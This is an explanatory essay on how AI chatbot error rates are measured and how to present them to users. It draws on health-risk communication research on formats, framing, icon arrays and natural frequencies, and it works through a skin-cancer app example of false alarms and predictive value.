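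Outside auditors decide for themselves what counts as an error. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports on a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That label presumably leaves out answers with milder faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Someone who saw only the 90% figure could easily conclude that nine answers in ten were false.

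The table puts these rates side by side.

| Rate | Source | Reference class | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Aigazine | Claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT use | An incorrect claim |
| 5.8% | Aigazine | Responses by the same model | At least one major error |
| 5.9% | Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Seven products' answers on voting logistics, October 2026 | An error that could mislead a voter |
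| 13.9% | Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | The same answers | An outdated or inaccurate stated fact |
| 12% | de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models' English answers on voting in ten states, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate |
| 29% | de la Fuente and colleagues | The same answers | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate |
| About 20% | Houston | Five chatbots' answers to medical questions | "Highly problematic" |
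| About 36% | Bloomberg Government | Four chatbots' answers to election questions | At least one factual error |
| 90% | Bloomberg Government | The same answers | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources |

Nobody could rank AI products from this table, because almost every row differs from the others in its questions, its standard or both. The rates for election questions alone range from 5.9% to 90%.

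Even a carefully defined standard can be disputed. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the English answers could seriously mislead a voter, and they describe the incomplete ones as accurate but missing useful information. Yet their marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a failure such as a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, and by that definition all 29% were potentially harmful.

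A product's name doesn't determine which error rate applies either. Reports on OpenAI's tests give at least two rates of incorrect claims for GPT-5. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (August 2025) gives 9.6%, while Aigazine's later report gives 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers. Someone who remembers only that "GPT-5" has a 1.1% error rate could be using a version whose reported rate is nearly nine times as high.

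### Can a single number be honest?

One could object that no error rate for a general-purpose chatbot can be honest, because people ask it about everything and the mix of questions keeps changing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%.

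Suppose Claude gets a third of election questions wrong and 3% of everything else. Its overall error rate would be 3.2% in an ordinary week and 4.5% on Election Day, when a larger share of questions are about the election, even though the model hadn't changed. Both figures would be correct, but either would lead a voter to badly underestimate the risk of getting a wrong answer about the election.

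An overall error rate can be honest if the company says what it covers, but it is not much help to someone with a particular question. It is like telling someone who asks about tomorrow's weather that it rains on 30% of days in their city. Forecasters do better by counting only days with similar conditions, and a chatbot company could likewise give separate error rates for questions about voting, medicines or tax.

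Choosing the categories is difficult, though. A question in Spanish about postal voting in Michigan could be grouped with other questions about voting, postal ballots or Michigan, or with other questions in Spanish, and a chatbot may have a different error rate on each group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest category for which reliable statistics exist. Narrower categories are more relevant, but researchers have fewer checked answers in each, so their error rates are less certain. If 5 of 100 checked answers are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

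De la Fuente and colleagues marked 150 practical answers per model in each language, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 64% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That margin doesn't account for their choice of states, which they picked partly because the rules there had recently changed. They say the results aren't an estimate of typical performance nationwide.

Topics can also be too broad. A single worldwide error rate for "elections" would hide local differences. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that voting rules differ across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, so a chatbot could be reliable about the date of a national election and poor on one county's postal ballots. Anchor Change reports that the think tank Demos found misinformation in response to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies.

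Still, a company wouldn't need a separate rate for every kind of question, only for those where a separate rate would change how users behave. The nonprofit found that accuracy on its election questions depended more on the product than on the question, which supports giving each product its own rate for voting. The results for Muse Spark support separate rates for English and Spanish, but GPT-5.5's gap between the languages was small enough that chance might explain it.

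The amount of testing seems manageable. Fifty topics in two languages, with 200 marked answers per combination, would be 20,000 answers per product. The nonprofit's researchers collected 151,872 answers from seven products. Marking answers is slower than collecting them. Seven analysts, helped by a language model, worked on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit of 2,400 responses. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could do that much work, even if it had to repeat some of it whenever the model or its search tools changed.

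So the objection is a good reason not to rely on one overall number, but not to withhold rates altogether. A useful rate would be published with the product, topic and language it covers, what counts as an error, and the month of the test. Users would then need to know which rate applied to their question. Weather forecasters work out which past days tomorrow resembles, so people who check the forecast don't have to. A chatbot could similarly sort each question by topic and display the matching rate, although it would display the wrong rate for any question it misclassified.

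## Which formats make an error rate easiest to understand?

Suppose a company tests its chatbot and finds that 5 of every 100 answers to health questions contain a mistake. It could tell users that 5% of these answers are wrong, that 1 in 20 is wrong, that 95 in 100 are right, or that the chatbot makes occasional mistakes. It could also draw 100 symbols and color five of them. Readers respond differently to these formats, even though they all describe the same test result. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors and drug companies choose among the same formats to describe the chance of a side effect.

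### How good is the evidence?

A large review project called Making Numbers Meaningful covered 316 articles, published up to 2020, on explaining health probabilities to patients and the public. Two of its reports, both by Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), cover how people take in a single probability, the task closest to reading an error rate. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* looked at whether people could read, remember, compare and classify the numbers and calculate with them. *Part 2* looked mainly at how large the probability seemed to people, how they felt about it and what they intended to do.

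The reviewers split each study into "findings", each of which compares formats on one outcome. A study that compared three formats on three outcomes would produce nine findings (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025, *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*). Part 1 covers 218 findings and Part 2 covers 466.

Two experts scored each finding's credibility from 1 to 10, and the team set aside findings that scored 4 or lower. The team graded evidence as strong when there were at least two findings, some of them highly credible, and nearly all agreed. It graded evidence as moderate when the findings were less credible, or when some showed an effect and others showed none. A single highly credible finding counted as weak evidence. The team called evidence insufficient when findings pointed in opposite directions, or when there was only a single finding of middling credibility.

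Of the 64 conclusions in the Part 1 tables, 40 rest on insufficient evidence and 17 on weak evidence. One reason is that researchers used the same name for different measures. "Computation" could mean anything from subtracting one percentage from another to working out a relative increase, and some articles didn't make clear whether participants could still see the number when they answered questions about it. The reviewers also sorted the findings so finely that many groups contained only one or two. So "insufficient" usually means that too few studies have repeated the same comparison, not that the format makes no difference.

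The other seven conclusions had strong or moderate support:

- People remember a probability better from an icon array of human figures than from one made of blocks (strong).
- They calculate more accurately with rates that share a denominator (strong).
- They find the group with the best survival more easily on a survival curve than on a mortality curve (strong).
- They compare probabilities more easily when an icon array groups the affected cases together instead of scattering them (moderate).
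- They calculate better from a chart with numbers on it than from either the chart or the numbers alone (moderate).
- They choose a gamble over a sure thing more often when the options describe deaths instead of lives saved (moderate).
- Adding the population average to a personal risk doesn't affect how well they read it (moderate).

The second conclusion is useful to a company that publishes error rates for several topics, because readers can compare "3 in 100 answers about medicines and 12 in 100 about voting" more easily than "1 in 33 and 1 in 8".

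The reviews mostly report which format did better and seldom by how much, so a result graded "strong" could be a small difference that several teams have found.

### Are counts easier than percentages?

Common advice is to replace percentages with counts. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks*, for example, recommends telling a patient that a treatment works in eight patients out of ten. Two publications in 2011 reached opposite conclusions about this advice. The Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses evidence on health care, reviewed 35 studies of patients, doctors and medical students and concluded that people understood "natural frequencies" better than probabilities, as O'Reilly (2011) reported in *Communicating health risks can be tricky*. Woloshin and Schwartz concluded from a trial that natural frequencies were not the best format for describing a treatment's benefits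 and harms.

Woloshin and Schwartz gave nearly 3,000 US adults a table of data about a drug and asked them 18 questions about it. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the tables came in five versions:

- counts out of 1,000
- counts out of whatever round number kept the top figure above 1
- percentages
- percentages with the first kind of count
- percentages with the second kind of count

People in the trial answered between 13 and 14 questions correctly on average, so the format seems to have made only a modest difference. Ancker and colleagues rate the trial as highly credible and report that people could read percentages better than counts out of 1,000 or the two combined.

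Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, argues that the contradiction between the two publications comes from their definitions, not their data. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage introduced the term "natural frequencies" for linked counts from one group of people, which help readers work out what a positive test result means. That is more specific than a count out of 1,000, but many writers now use the term for any count. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* applies it to "a one in five chance". *Communicating the Benefits and Harms of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, an evaluation of 41 German leaflets and booklets, gives "80 out of 100" as an example and treats such numbers as a mark of quality.

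When people use the term "natural frequencies" loosely, they can end up using evidence about one task to support advice about another. Linked counts can make a hard calculation easier, but reading "5 in 100" requires no calculation. Comparing treatments is also a different task from reading a single rate. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) favored natural frequencies in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, but they were testing ways to describe how much statins reduce a person's risk.

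For a single rate, neither "5%" nor "5 in 100" has a consistent advantage. Apart from Woloshin and Schwartz's trial, Ancker and colleagues found three usable comparisons of how well people read or remembered the two formats. One favored percentages, one slightly favored counts and one found no difference. On calculation, three findings favored percentages, one favored counts and five found no difference. Ancker and colleagues therefore called the evidence insufficient on both outcomes, but they found strong evidence that a probability seems equally large in either format.

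*Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports a trial that supports the same conclusion. Its 245 participants showed no significant difference in comprehension whether they had to convert percentages into frequencies or frequencies into percentages.

Counts may seem clearer partly because writers who use them tend to name the reference class, since "5 out of 100" raises the question "100 what?" "A 5% chance of error" leaves the reference class out, and the rain forecasts showed how badly people guess it. But a percentage can name it just as clearly, as in "5% of answers to health questions contain a mistake". *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* notes that researchers often confuse the choice between a percentage and a pair of whole numbers with the independent choice between describing a single event and describing a set of events.

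Whether a figure describes a group or a single case can change people's judgments even when the numbers are the same. In *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk* (Price, Carlock and colleagues, 2022), 218 students briefly saw pictures of 100 jelly beans, of which 5 to 25 were red. Some students estimated the percentage that were red. Others judged the probability that a randomly chosen bean would be red, and they gave higher answers, although the correct figure was the same. The students were making estimates rather than reading a stated figure, so this is only indirect evidence about error rates. But it suggests that "5% of answers like this one are wrong" and "this answer has a 5% chance of being wrong" may not feel equivalent.

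### Does "1 in 20" mean the same to readers as 5%?

A probability seems larger when written as "1 in" some number. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this effect as strong, with 16 findings that show it and 6 that don't. The effect may not be large, however. Sirota and colleagues, whose experiments produced some of the findings on each side, called it "a smaller-than-you-think phenomenon" in their paper's title.

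Rates in the "1 in" format are also awkward to compare, because a bigger second number means a smaller risk: "1 in 50" is lower than "1 in 20". In two highly credible findings, people picked out the larger risk more successfully from rates with a shared denominator than from "1 in" rates. Two other findings showed no difference between those formats, and in one of them "1 in" rates did better than percentages. Ancker and colleagues rate this evidence as weak. Most rates also have to be rounded to fit the "1 in" format, so 6% becomes "about 1 in 17".

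A format that makes errors seem more likely could counter people's tendency to be overconfident in AI answers, but it could also lead them to check answers unnecessarily. Ancker and colleagues observe that there is no gold standard for how large a health risk should seem, so a communicator has to decide whether a persuasive format serves the purpose. For AI errors, the checking rule from earlier provides a rough standard. With $50 at stake and a break-even rate of 4.2%, a user should accept answers from a system that is wrong 3% of the time. If "1 in 33" makes the rate feel more like 5%, that user will make checks that aren't worth the time.

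### Can words such as "rarely" replace a number?

The European Commission has official words for how often drug side effects occur. "Common", for instance, means that a side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. Ancker and colleagues reviewed twelve highly credible findings, which together showed that the official words made side effects seem more likely, more worrying or both than the official numbers did. They grade this evidence as strong.

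Six findings give strong evidence that words and numbers leave different impressions of a risk. Whether words make the risk seem larger or smaller depends on the words used, and for some wordings it is hard to predict. In one study, verbal descriptions made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. A notice that a chatbot is "rarely" wrong could therefore make one company's users too cautious and another's too relaxed.

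Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, the words would be too imprecise to help people decide whether to check an answer. Under the Commission's scheme, mistakes would be "common" for a chatbot that is wrong 1.5% of the time and for one that is wrong 9% of the time. With $50 at stake, only the second chatbot's answers are worth checking.

Readers seem to prefer numbers, with or without words, to words alone. Eight of thirteen findings showed this preference, three found no preference, and two favored words. The reviewers consider the evidence for this preference moderate.

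One finding suggests that putting a word next to a number helps people read or remember the number, and weak evidence suggests that labels help people place a figure in a category such as "normal" or "abnormal". But a 5% error rate is low for film trivia and high for the dose of a medicine, so a company that labels it "low" has judged the stakes without knowing them.

### Do extra decimals help?

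Decimals seem to make a rate harder to remember and to believe. Witteman and colleagues tested this in a large study using percentages from an online cancer risk calculator. Ancker and colleagues report that people remembered whole numbers best, and that recall fell with each extra digit up to three decimal places. Part 2 adds that people trusted the figures most when they had one decimal place or none. Risks with more digits also seemed larger, although the effect didn't increase steadily with each digit. The reviewers rate the evidence as weak because all three results come from one study, but nothing in the reviews contradicts it.

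Another reason to avoid decimals in AI error rates is that the tests are rarely precise enough to justify them. After a test of only 100 answers, even the 5 in "5%" is uncertain, so "5.0%" suggests more precision than the test supports.

Rates below 1% are harder to round. The reported error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking were 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses, and rounding the first to 1% would overstate it by a quarter. A company could instead use counts, such as "8 out of every 1,000 claims" and "58 out of every 1,000 responses", which avoid decimals and keep the denominators the same.

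### "95 right" or "5 wrong"?

AI companies can describe the same test result as accuracy or as error. Researchers call a description a gain frame if it describes the good outcome and a loss frame if it describes the bad one. In all eleven findings about good events, such as a vaccine working, the event seemed more likely in a gain frame, and Ancker and colleagues grade that evidence as strong. They grade the evidence for bad events, such as side effects, as moderate, because the event seemed more likely in a loss frame in four findings and the frame had no effect in four others.

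A chatbot's error rate can be stated as the frequency of a good event, a right answer, or of a bad event, a wrong answer. "95 out of 100 answers are right" should therefore make the chatbot seem more reliable than "5 out of 100 answers are wrong", but it is unclear by how much.

Statistical training doesn't appear to protect people from being swayed by how a risk is worded. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a survey mailed to every doctor in Geneva and to 1,121 recently hospitalized patients. It presented results from a fictional drug trial. Some people read that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one, while others read that 4% died on the new drug and 6% on the old one. The wording biased doctors and patients to a similar degree. People judged most accurately when they were given survival,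 mortality and the relative reduction in deaths together.

The Geneva figures also show why framing matters when people compare systems. Survival rises by only two percentage points, but deaths fall by a third. Similarly, a chatbot that gets 98 of 100 answers right sounds barely better than one that gets 95 right, although the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

People show no clear preference between frames (moderate evidence), so asking users which version they like won't show which one to use. Stating both seems fairest, as in "Out of every 100 answers, 95 are right and 5 contain a mistake." The Geneva survey gives that some support. But people who read both frames may not react midway between those who read only one or the other. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes an experiment in which people chose between a more effective but more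 toxic treatment and a gentler one. Those who read only the negative version found the toxic treatment less desirable than did those who read only the positive version or both.

### What does an icon array add?

When people read "5 in 100", they may pay more attention to the 5 than to the 100. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. In two experiments by Yamagishi, feelings about a risk depended more on the number of cases than on the size of the group they came from. However, Ancker and colleagues found that nine findings on this effect conflicted.

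An icon array for a 5% error rate shows 100 symbols, with five in a second color, so the reader sees the 95 correct answers as well as the five wrong ones. Strong evidence shows that people think a probability is larger when they see only the affected cases than when they see the whole array or read a count. A bar that shows only the affected cases has the same effect. Weak evidence suggests that adding a row of icons for only the affected cases to a number makes questions about the number harder to answer.

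People judge a probability to be smaller when they see a full array instead of a number (strong evidence). Adding a full array to a count such as "5 in 100" doesn't change how large the probability seems (strong evidence), so a company that shows both is unlikely to alarm or reassure people unduly. The array may also help people see which of two rates is higher (weak evidence), but findings conflict on whether it helps them read or remember a single rate.

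People remembered probabilities better from icons shaped like human figures than from blocks or other abstract shapes. Two highly credible findings support this, which is enough for a grade of strong. In three other findings, the shape of the icons made no difference to how large the probability seemed.

Using icon arrays for AI requires care about what each icon represents. In a medical array, each figure is a patient, but a chatbot's error rate counts answers. Showing 100 people with five in red would suggest that 5% of users get wrong answers and everyone else is safe, when a heavy user will see many errors. Speech bubbles or pages would correctly represent answers, but they may lack the memory advantage of human figures.

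People compare probabilities more easily when the affected icons are grouped together than when they are scattered (moderate evidence). According to Ancker and colleagues, scattering doesn't change how large a probability seems (also moderate evidence). But in the jelly bean experiment, which came too late for their review, students who saw scattered beans gave higher estimates than those who saw grouped ones. The students had only 1.2 seconds to look, too little time to count, so the effect may be weaker for people who can study the picture.

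### Are bar charts better?

Bar charts are the most obvious alternative to icon arrays, and neither format is better overall. People think the same probability is larger when they see it in a bar chart than in an icon array (two findings, moderate evidence). In one highly credible finding, recall was slightly better with bar charts than with several other graphics, but in another it was better with icon arrays than with horizontal bars.

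Bar charts have an advantage for calculation if they are labeled with numbers. Ancker and colleagues give moderate support to combining graphics with numbers, such as a bar chart labeled with percentages. Such a chart could help someone work out how much more often one assistant is wrong than another. But bar charts can easily mislead. One finding was that people were worse at picking the largest value when the axis started at 400 instead of zero.

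A chatbot's maker could also animate the graphic or make it interactive. The reviewers' commentary, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, concludes that there is too little evidence to support either. In one highly credible finding, people who drew the probability on an interactive graphic were worse at choosing the treatment with the lowest risk than people who saw a still icon array.

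### Do icon arrays help people who struggle with numbers?

Specialists often recommend icon arrays especially for people with low numeracy, who find numbers difficult. Price and colleagues cite experiments in which arrays improved people's understanding of how much a treatment reduces risk, and others in which arrays made people less influenced by framing. They also cite three studies that found no advantage over numbers.

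The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews don't establish who benefits. Ancker and colleagues didn't analyze results by numeracy because too few comparable articles reported it, and researchers had measured it in very different ways. In one study, adding a second array that showed the average risk for comparison didn't help people distinguish between risk levels, and it may have made less numerate people worse at it. In another, less numerate people considered scattered arrays more truthful than grouped ones, although scattered arrays are harder to read.

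Reading graphs takes a separate skill, called graph literacy, and a person who is comfortable with percentages may have little of it. Price and colleagues didn't measure graph literacy, but they suggest that it might explain why arrays help some people and not others. Until research shows who benefits, the safest course is to put the number next to the picture, so that a reader who can't use one can use the other.

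### Do icon arrays lead to better decisions?

Most of these studies measured what people understood or felt, but Price and colleagues (*Judgment and Decision Making*) tested whether icon arrays improve choices. On each of 75 turns, students decided whether to try to defuse a bomb. They gained 10 points if they succeeded and lost more than that if the bomb exploded. The chance of an explosion ranged from 5% to 25%, and the students saw it either as a percentage or as an array of 100 icons.

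The size of the loss also varied. With a 5% chance of an explosion, it was 90, 190 or 290 points, so a student who took the risk would gain 5 points on average in the first case, break even in the second and lose 5 in the third. The choice is much like deciding whether to act on an AI answer without checking it, which usually saves a little time but occasionally leads to a large loss.

A perfect player, who took every good risk and no bad ones, could have expected to earn 125 points. The table shows how many points the students' choices were worth on average, with luck removed.

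| Experiment | Percentages | Scattered icon arrays | Grouped icon arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (88 students) | 21 | 23 | Not tested |
| Second (113 students) | 26 | 31 | 23 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the second experiment, scattered arrays made students take fewer risks, especially when an explosion was relatively likely, but they took fewer good risks as well as fewer bad ones. The students' numeracy made no consistent difference to the results.

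The experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the task was hard. Price and colleagues point out that no student saw a number and an array together, that arrays may help more with probabilities below 1%, and that the result of each risk appeared immediately, which may have distracted students from the probabilities. Still, students who read a plain percentage earned only about a fifth of what was available. Most college students can easily read "5%", so they may have needed more help weighing the probability against the loss than understanding it.

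### Should users see how uncertain the rate is?

A company that has checked only 100 answers could show how imprecise its error rate is by writing "about 5 in 100, but possibly between 2 and 11". Three findings in Ancker and colleagues provide weak evidence that people find a single figure easier to read than a range. Twelve findings conflict on whether showing uncertainty makes a probability seem larger or more worrying.

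How wide a range is may matter more than whether one is given. In one study in Part 2, confidence intervals made an estimate less credible only when they were wide, and wide intervals also made the probability seem larger. The reviewers consider the evidence on trust insufficient, so this finding is only suggestive.

The company should show the range if it would change what the user does. With $50 at stake, a range of 2% to 11% includes the break-even rate of 4.2%, so the user can't tell whether checking is worthwhile. With $5,000 at stake, checking is worthwhile at any rate in the range. The company can also narrow the range by checking more answers. If it checked 1,000 and found 50 wrong, the plausible range would shrink to about 4% to 6.5%, and leaving it out would conceal much less.

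### Which version should a company use?

The table shows the same 5% rate in each format, with the Making Numbers Meaningful grades where they exist.

| Version | Likely effect on readers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "5% of answers to health questions contain a mistake" | Seems as large as the matching count | Strong |
| | Easier or harder to read than a count | Insufficient |
| "5 out of every 100 answers to health questions contain a mistake" | As for the percentage | As for the percentage |
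| "1 in 20 answers contains a mistake" | Seems larger than 5% | Strong |
| | Harder to compare with other rates | Weak |
| "Answers are rarely wrong" | Leaves a different impression from the number, in a direction that is hard to predict | Strong |
| "4.87% of answers contain a mistake" | Harder to remember, less trusted | Weak |
| "95 out of every 100 answers are right" | Makes the system seem more reliable than "5 wrong" does | Moderate to strong |
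| "Out of every 100 answers, 95 are right and 5 contain a mistake" | May reduce the bias from either frame | One survey about a drug, not graded |
| Count with a full icon array | Seems as large as the count alone | Strong |
| | Easier to compare with other rates | Weak |
| Five colored icons with no others | Seems larger than the count | Strong |
| "About 5 in 100, possibly 2 to 11" | Harder to read | Weak |

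On this evidence, a sensible default is "Out of every 100 answers to health questions typed in English, 95 are right and 5 contain a mistake." A percentage would work equally well if the sentence still said which questions it covered. A grouped icon array is a reasonable addition where people have to compare several rates, but there is little reason to put one beside every answer. The case against "1 in 20", unexplained words and pictures of the errors alone is much stronger than the case for any one of the remaining formats over the others.

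## How can users be told about false alarms and misses?

Some AI products give a verdict, such as "suspicious mole" or "written by AI", and can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm flags something harmless, and a miss fails to flag something harmful. The two have very different consequences. A chatbot's maker can reasonably count all its wrong answers together, but adding false alarms to misses hides how often each happens, which is what users most need to know.

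Suppose people photograph 1,000 moles with a skin-cancer app, and 10 of the moles are cancerous. The app flags 9 of these 10, but it also flags 89 of the 990 harmless ones. That makes 90 mistakes, so the company could truthfully advertise the app as 91% accurate. Yet only 9 of the 98 flagged moles are cancerous, and the other 89 are false alarms. An app that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, even though it would miss all 10 cancers.

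Three other rates describe the app better:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of cancerous moles that the app flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless moles that it flags: 89 of 990, or about 9%.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged moles that are cancerous: 9 of 98, which also happens to be about 9%.

Someone whose mole the app has just flagged needs the predictive value.

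### How likely is a flagged mole to be cancerous?

A company might publish its test results as probabilities. The probability that a mole is cancerous is 1%. If a mole is cancerous, the probability that the app flags it is 90%. If a mole is harmless, the probability that the app flags it is 9%. The last two are *conditional probabilities*, because each applies only if a condition is met. To get from these figures to the predictive value, the user needs Bayes' theorem:

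P(cancer | flag) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

The fraction is the chance that a mole is both cancerous and flagged, divided by the chance that it is flagged at all.

Natural frequencies give the same information as linked counts from one group of moles, which fit into a tree:

```
                    1,000 moles
                  /             \
        10 cancerous           990 harmless
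         /        \              /       \
        9          1           89        901
     flagged   not flagged   flagged  not flagged
```

The user only has to add the two flagged groups, 9 and 89, to see that 9 of the 98 flagged moles are cancerous. The percentages don't show that harmless moles outnumber cancerous ones 99 to 1, so even a small share of the harmless ones is a lot of moles.

Specialists can make mistakes with probabilities too. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, describes a bowel cancer test in both natural frequencies and probabilities. In the natural frequency version, 30 of every 10,000 people have the cancer, and 15 of the 315 who test positive have it. The probability version gives the chance of having the cancer as .003% when it should be 0.3%, an error that is harder to make with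 "30 out of 10,000".

The tree also shows what the absence of a flag means. Of the 902 moles that the app doesn't flag, one is cancerous, so 99.9% of them are harmless. That is less impressive than it sounds because 99% of all the moles are harmless, and the app still misses one cancer in ten.

Although most flags are wrong, they are worth following up, because a flag raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 9%. If a $150 appointment with a dermatologist can reliably determine whether the user has cancer, then by the checking rule from earlier, it is worthwhile whenever an untreated cancer would cost the user more than about $1,600, which it surely would. But a user who thinks the flag is 90% likely to be right may feel a great deal of needless fear before the appointment.

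### Why does the predictive value depend on who uses the app?

The share of cases that have the condition is called the *base rate*. If the app's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, its predictive value still changes greatly with the base rate:

| Cancerous moles per 1,000 | Cancerous moles flagged | Harmless moles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 | 1% |
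| 10 | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 81 | 53% |

The bottom row might describe a clinic where doctors have already picked out the worrying moles. A company that tested its app there could say that most flags are right, but that would badly mislead people who photograph every mole they have.

A low false-positive rate can mislead in the same way. If a detector of AI-written essays has a false-positive rate of 1%, a teacher could easily think that 99% of flagged students cheated. But if 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector flags 40 of them, it would also flag about 10 of the 950 honest ones. About a fifth of the flagged essays would then be honest.

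### Can people work out the predictive value themselves?

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with medical tests. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, used a mammography problem with figures close to those for the mole app. The base rate is 1%, the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 9.6%, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having breast cancer. They cite David Eddy's 1982 report that 95 of 100 physicians estimated the chance at between 70% and 80%.

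Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, each in two versions. The versions used either probabilities or natural frequencies, and gave either all three figures or only the two needed for the last step. For the mole app, those two figures would be the 9 moles that are both cancerous and flagged, and the 98 flagged in total. The researchers checked the students' written working as well as their answers, and did not penalize arithmetic slips.

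| Information given | Solved with probabilities | Solved with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Three figures | 16% | 46% |
| Two figures | 28% | 50% |

The students' mistakes suggest how app users might go wrong. The most common mistake, in 14% of all answers, was to give the share of all cases that have both the condition and a positive result. For the mole app, that is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%, and a user who believed that figure might ignore a flag. About 6% of answers gave the sensitivity, which would be 90% for the app. Another 2% subtracted the false-positive rate from the sensitivity, which would give 81%.

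A second experiment, with 15 students, tested whether describing groups instead of individuals was enough to help. Students did no better, using the right method in 66 of 540 answers when the problem gave one person's probabilities and in 60 of 540 when it gave percentages of groups. Telling users that an app "flags 90% of cancerous moles and 9% of harmless ones" would therefore probably confuse them as much as giving probabilities for a single mole. Giving them counts that all come from the same 1,000 moles does help.

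Later results also favor natural frequencies over probabilities, but success rates vary widely. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of problems stated in probabilities and 45% of those stated in natural frequencies. The rate rose from 1% to 59% on one of the four tasks and by about 30 percentage points on each of the other three, which included problems with results from two or three tests.

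*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a meta-analysis meant to reconcile twenty years of such research. The full version was published in 2017. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), the meta-analysis found that using natural frequencies instead of probabilities raised the average success rate on these problems from 4% to 24%, but about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong.

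The Salzburg students may have done better than this average because they had advantages that someone looking at a flagged mole lacks. They spent about an hour on each set of 15 problems, wrote down their reasoning, and had solved 30 problems by the end. *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* found, as its title indicates, that practice alone can help about as much as brief training.

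The Making Numbers Meaningful project, which graded the evidence on single rates, doesn't yet show how well natural frequencies work for these problems. It puts them in a separate category, and its article on them was still in development when Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker described the project in 2025. The closest graded result is for the simpler task of comparing two risks. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found strong evidence that adding a graphic to the numbers makes the difference between them easier to calculate.

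### Why do natural frequencies help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's evolutionary explanation is that people and other animals learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time and keeping a rough tally, long before percentages existed. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an experienced physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a new disease. Eight of those 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, the physician can work out from just the two tallies, 8 and 95, that the chance of disease is 8 in 103. She doesn't have to think about the base rate, because the tallies already reflect it.

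The rival explanation is that natural frequencies make *nested sets* visible. The reader can see that the 9 cancerous flagged moles are among the 98 flagged moles, which are among the 1,000 moles in total. If this is right, people have no special ability to reason with counts, and any format that shows the groups clearly should help.

In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested the two accounts by looking at who solves the problem. Under the version of the evolutionary account they tested, people process natural frequencies automatically, whereas under the nested-sets account they have to analyze the problem. They found that individual differences in cognitive processing predicted success, which seems to fit the nested-sets account better.

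The two explanations are hard to separate because natural frequencies have both properties. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* even defines them as counts that preserve the way cases were sampled and make the relation of part to whole transparent. Tree diagrams offer some help, since a tree can show how a group divides whether its labels are counts or probabilities. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* compared all four combinations:

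| Format | Correct answers | Median time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in text | 6% | 4 min 36 s |
| Probabilities in a tree | 22% | 5 min 0 s |
| Natural frequencies in text | 42% | 4 min 36 s |
| Natural frequencies in a tree | 60% | 2 min 56 s |

The tree helped even when it showed probabilities, as the nested-sets account would predict. But people did better with natural frequencies in plain text than with a tree of probabilities, so drawing the structure doesn't fully replace counts. People answered most accurately and fastest with a tree of counts, so a company can choose that format without knowing which theory is right.

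### Why do so many people still get it wrong?

Weber and colleagues found that many participants who were given natural frequencies, the easier format, converted them into probabilities before trying to calculate. They discuss this as a possible case of the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a familiar method when a simpler one is available. School mathematics may have taught participants to use percentages for questions about chance.

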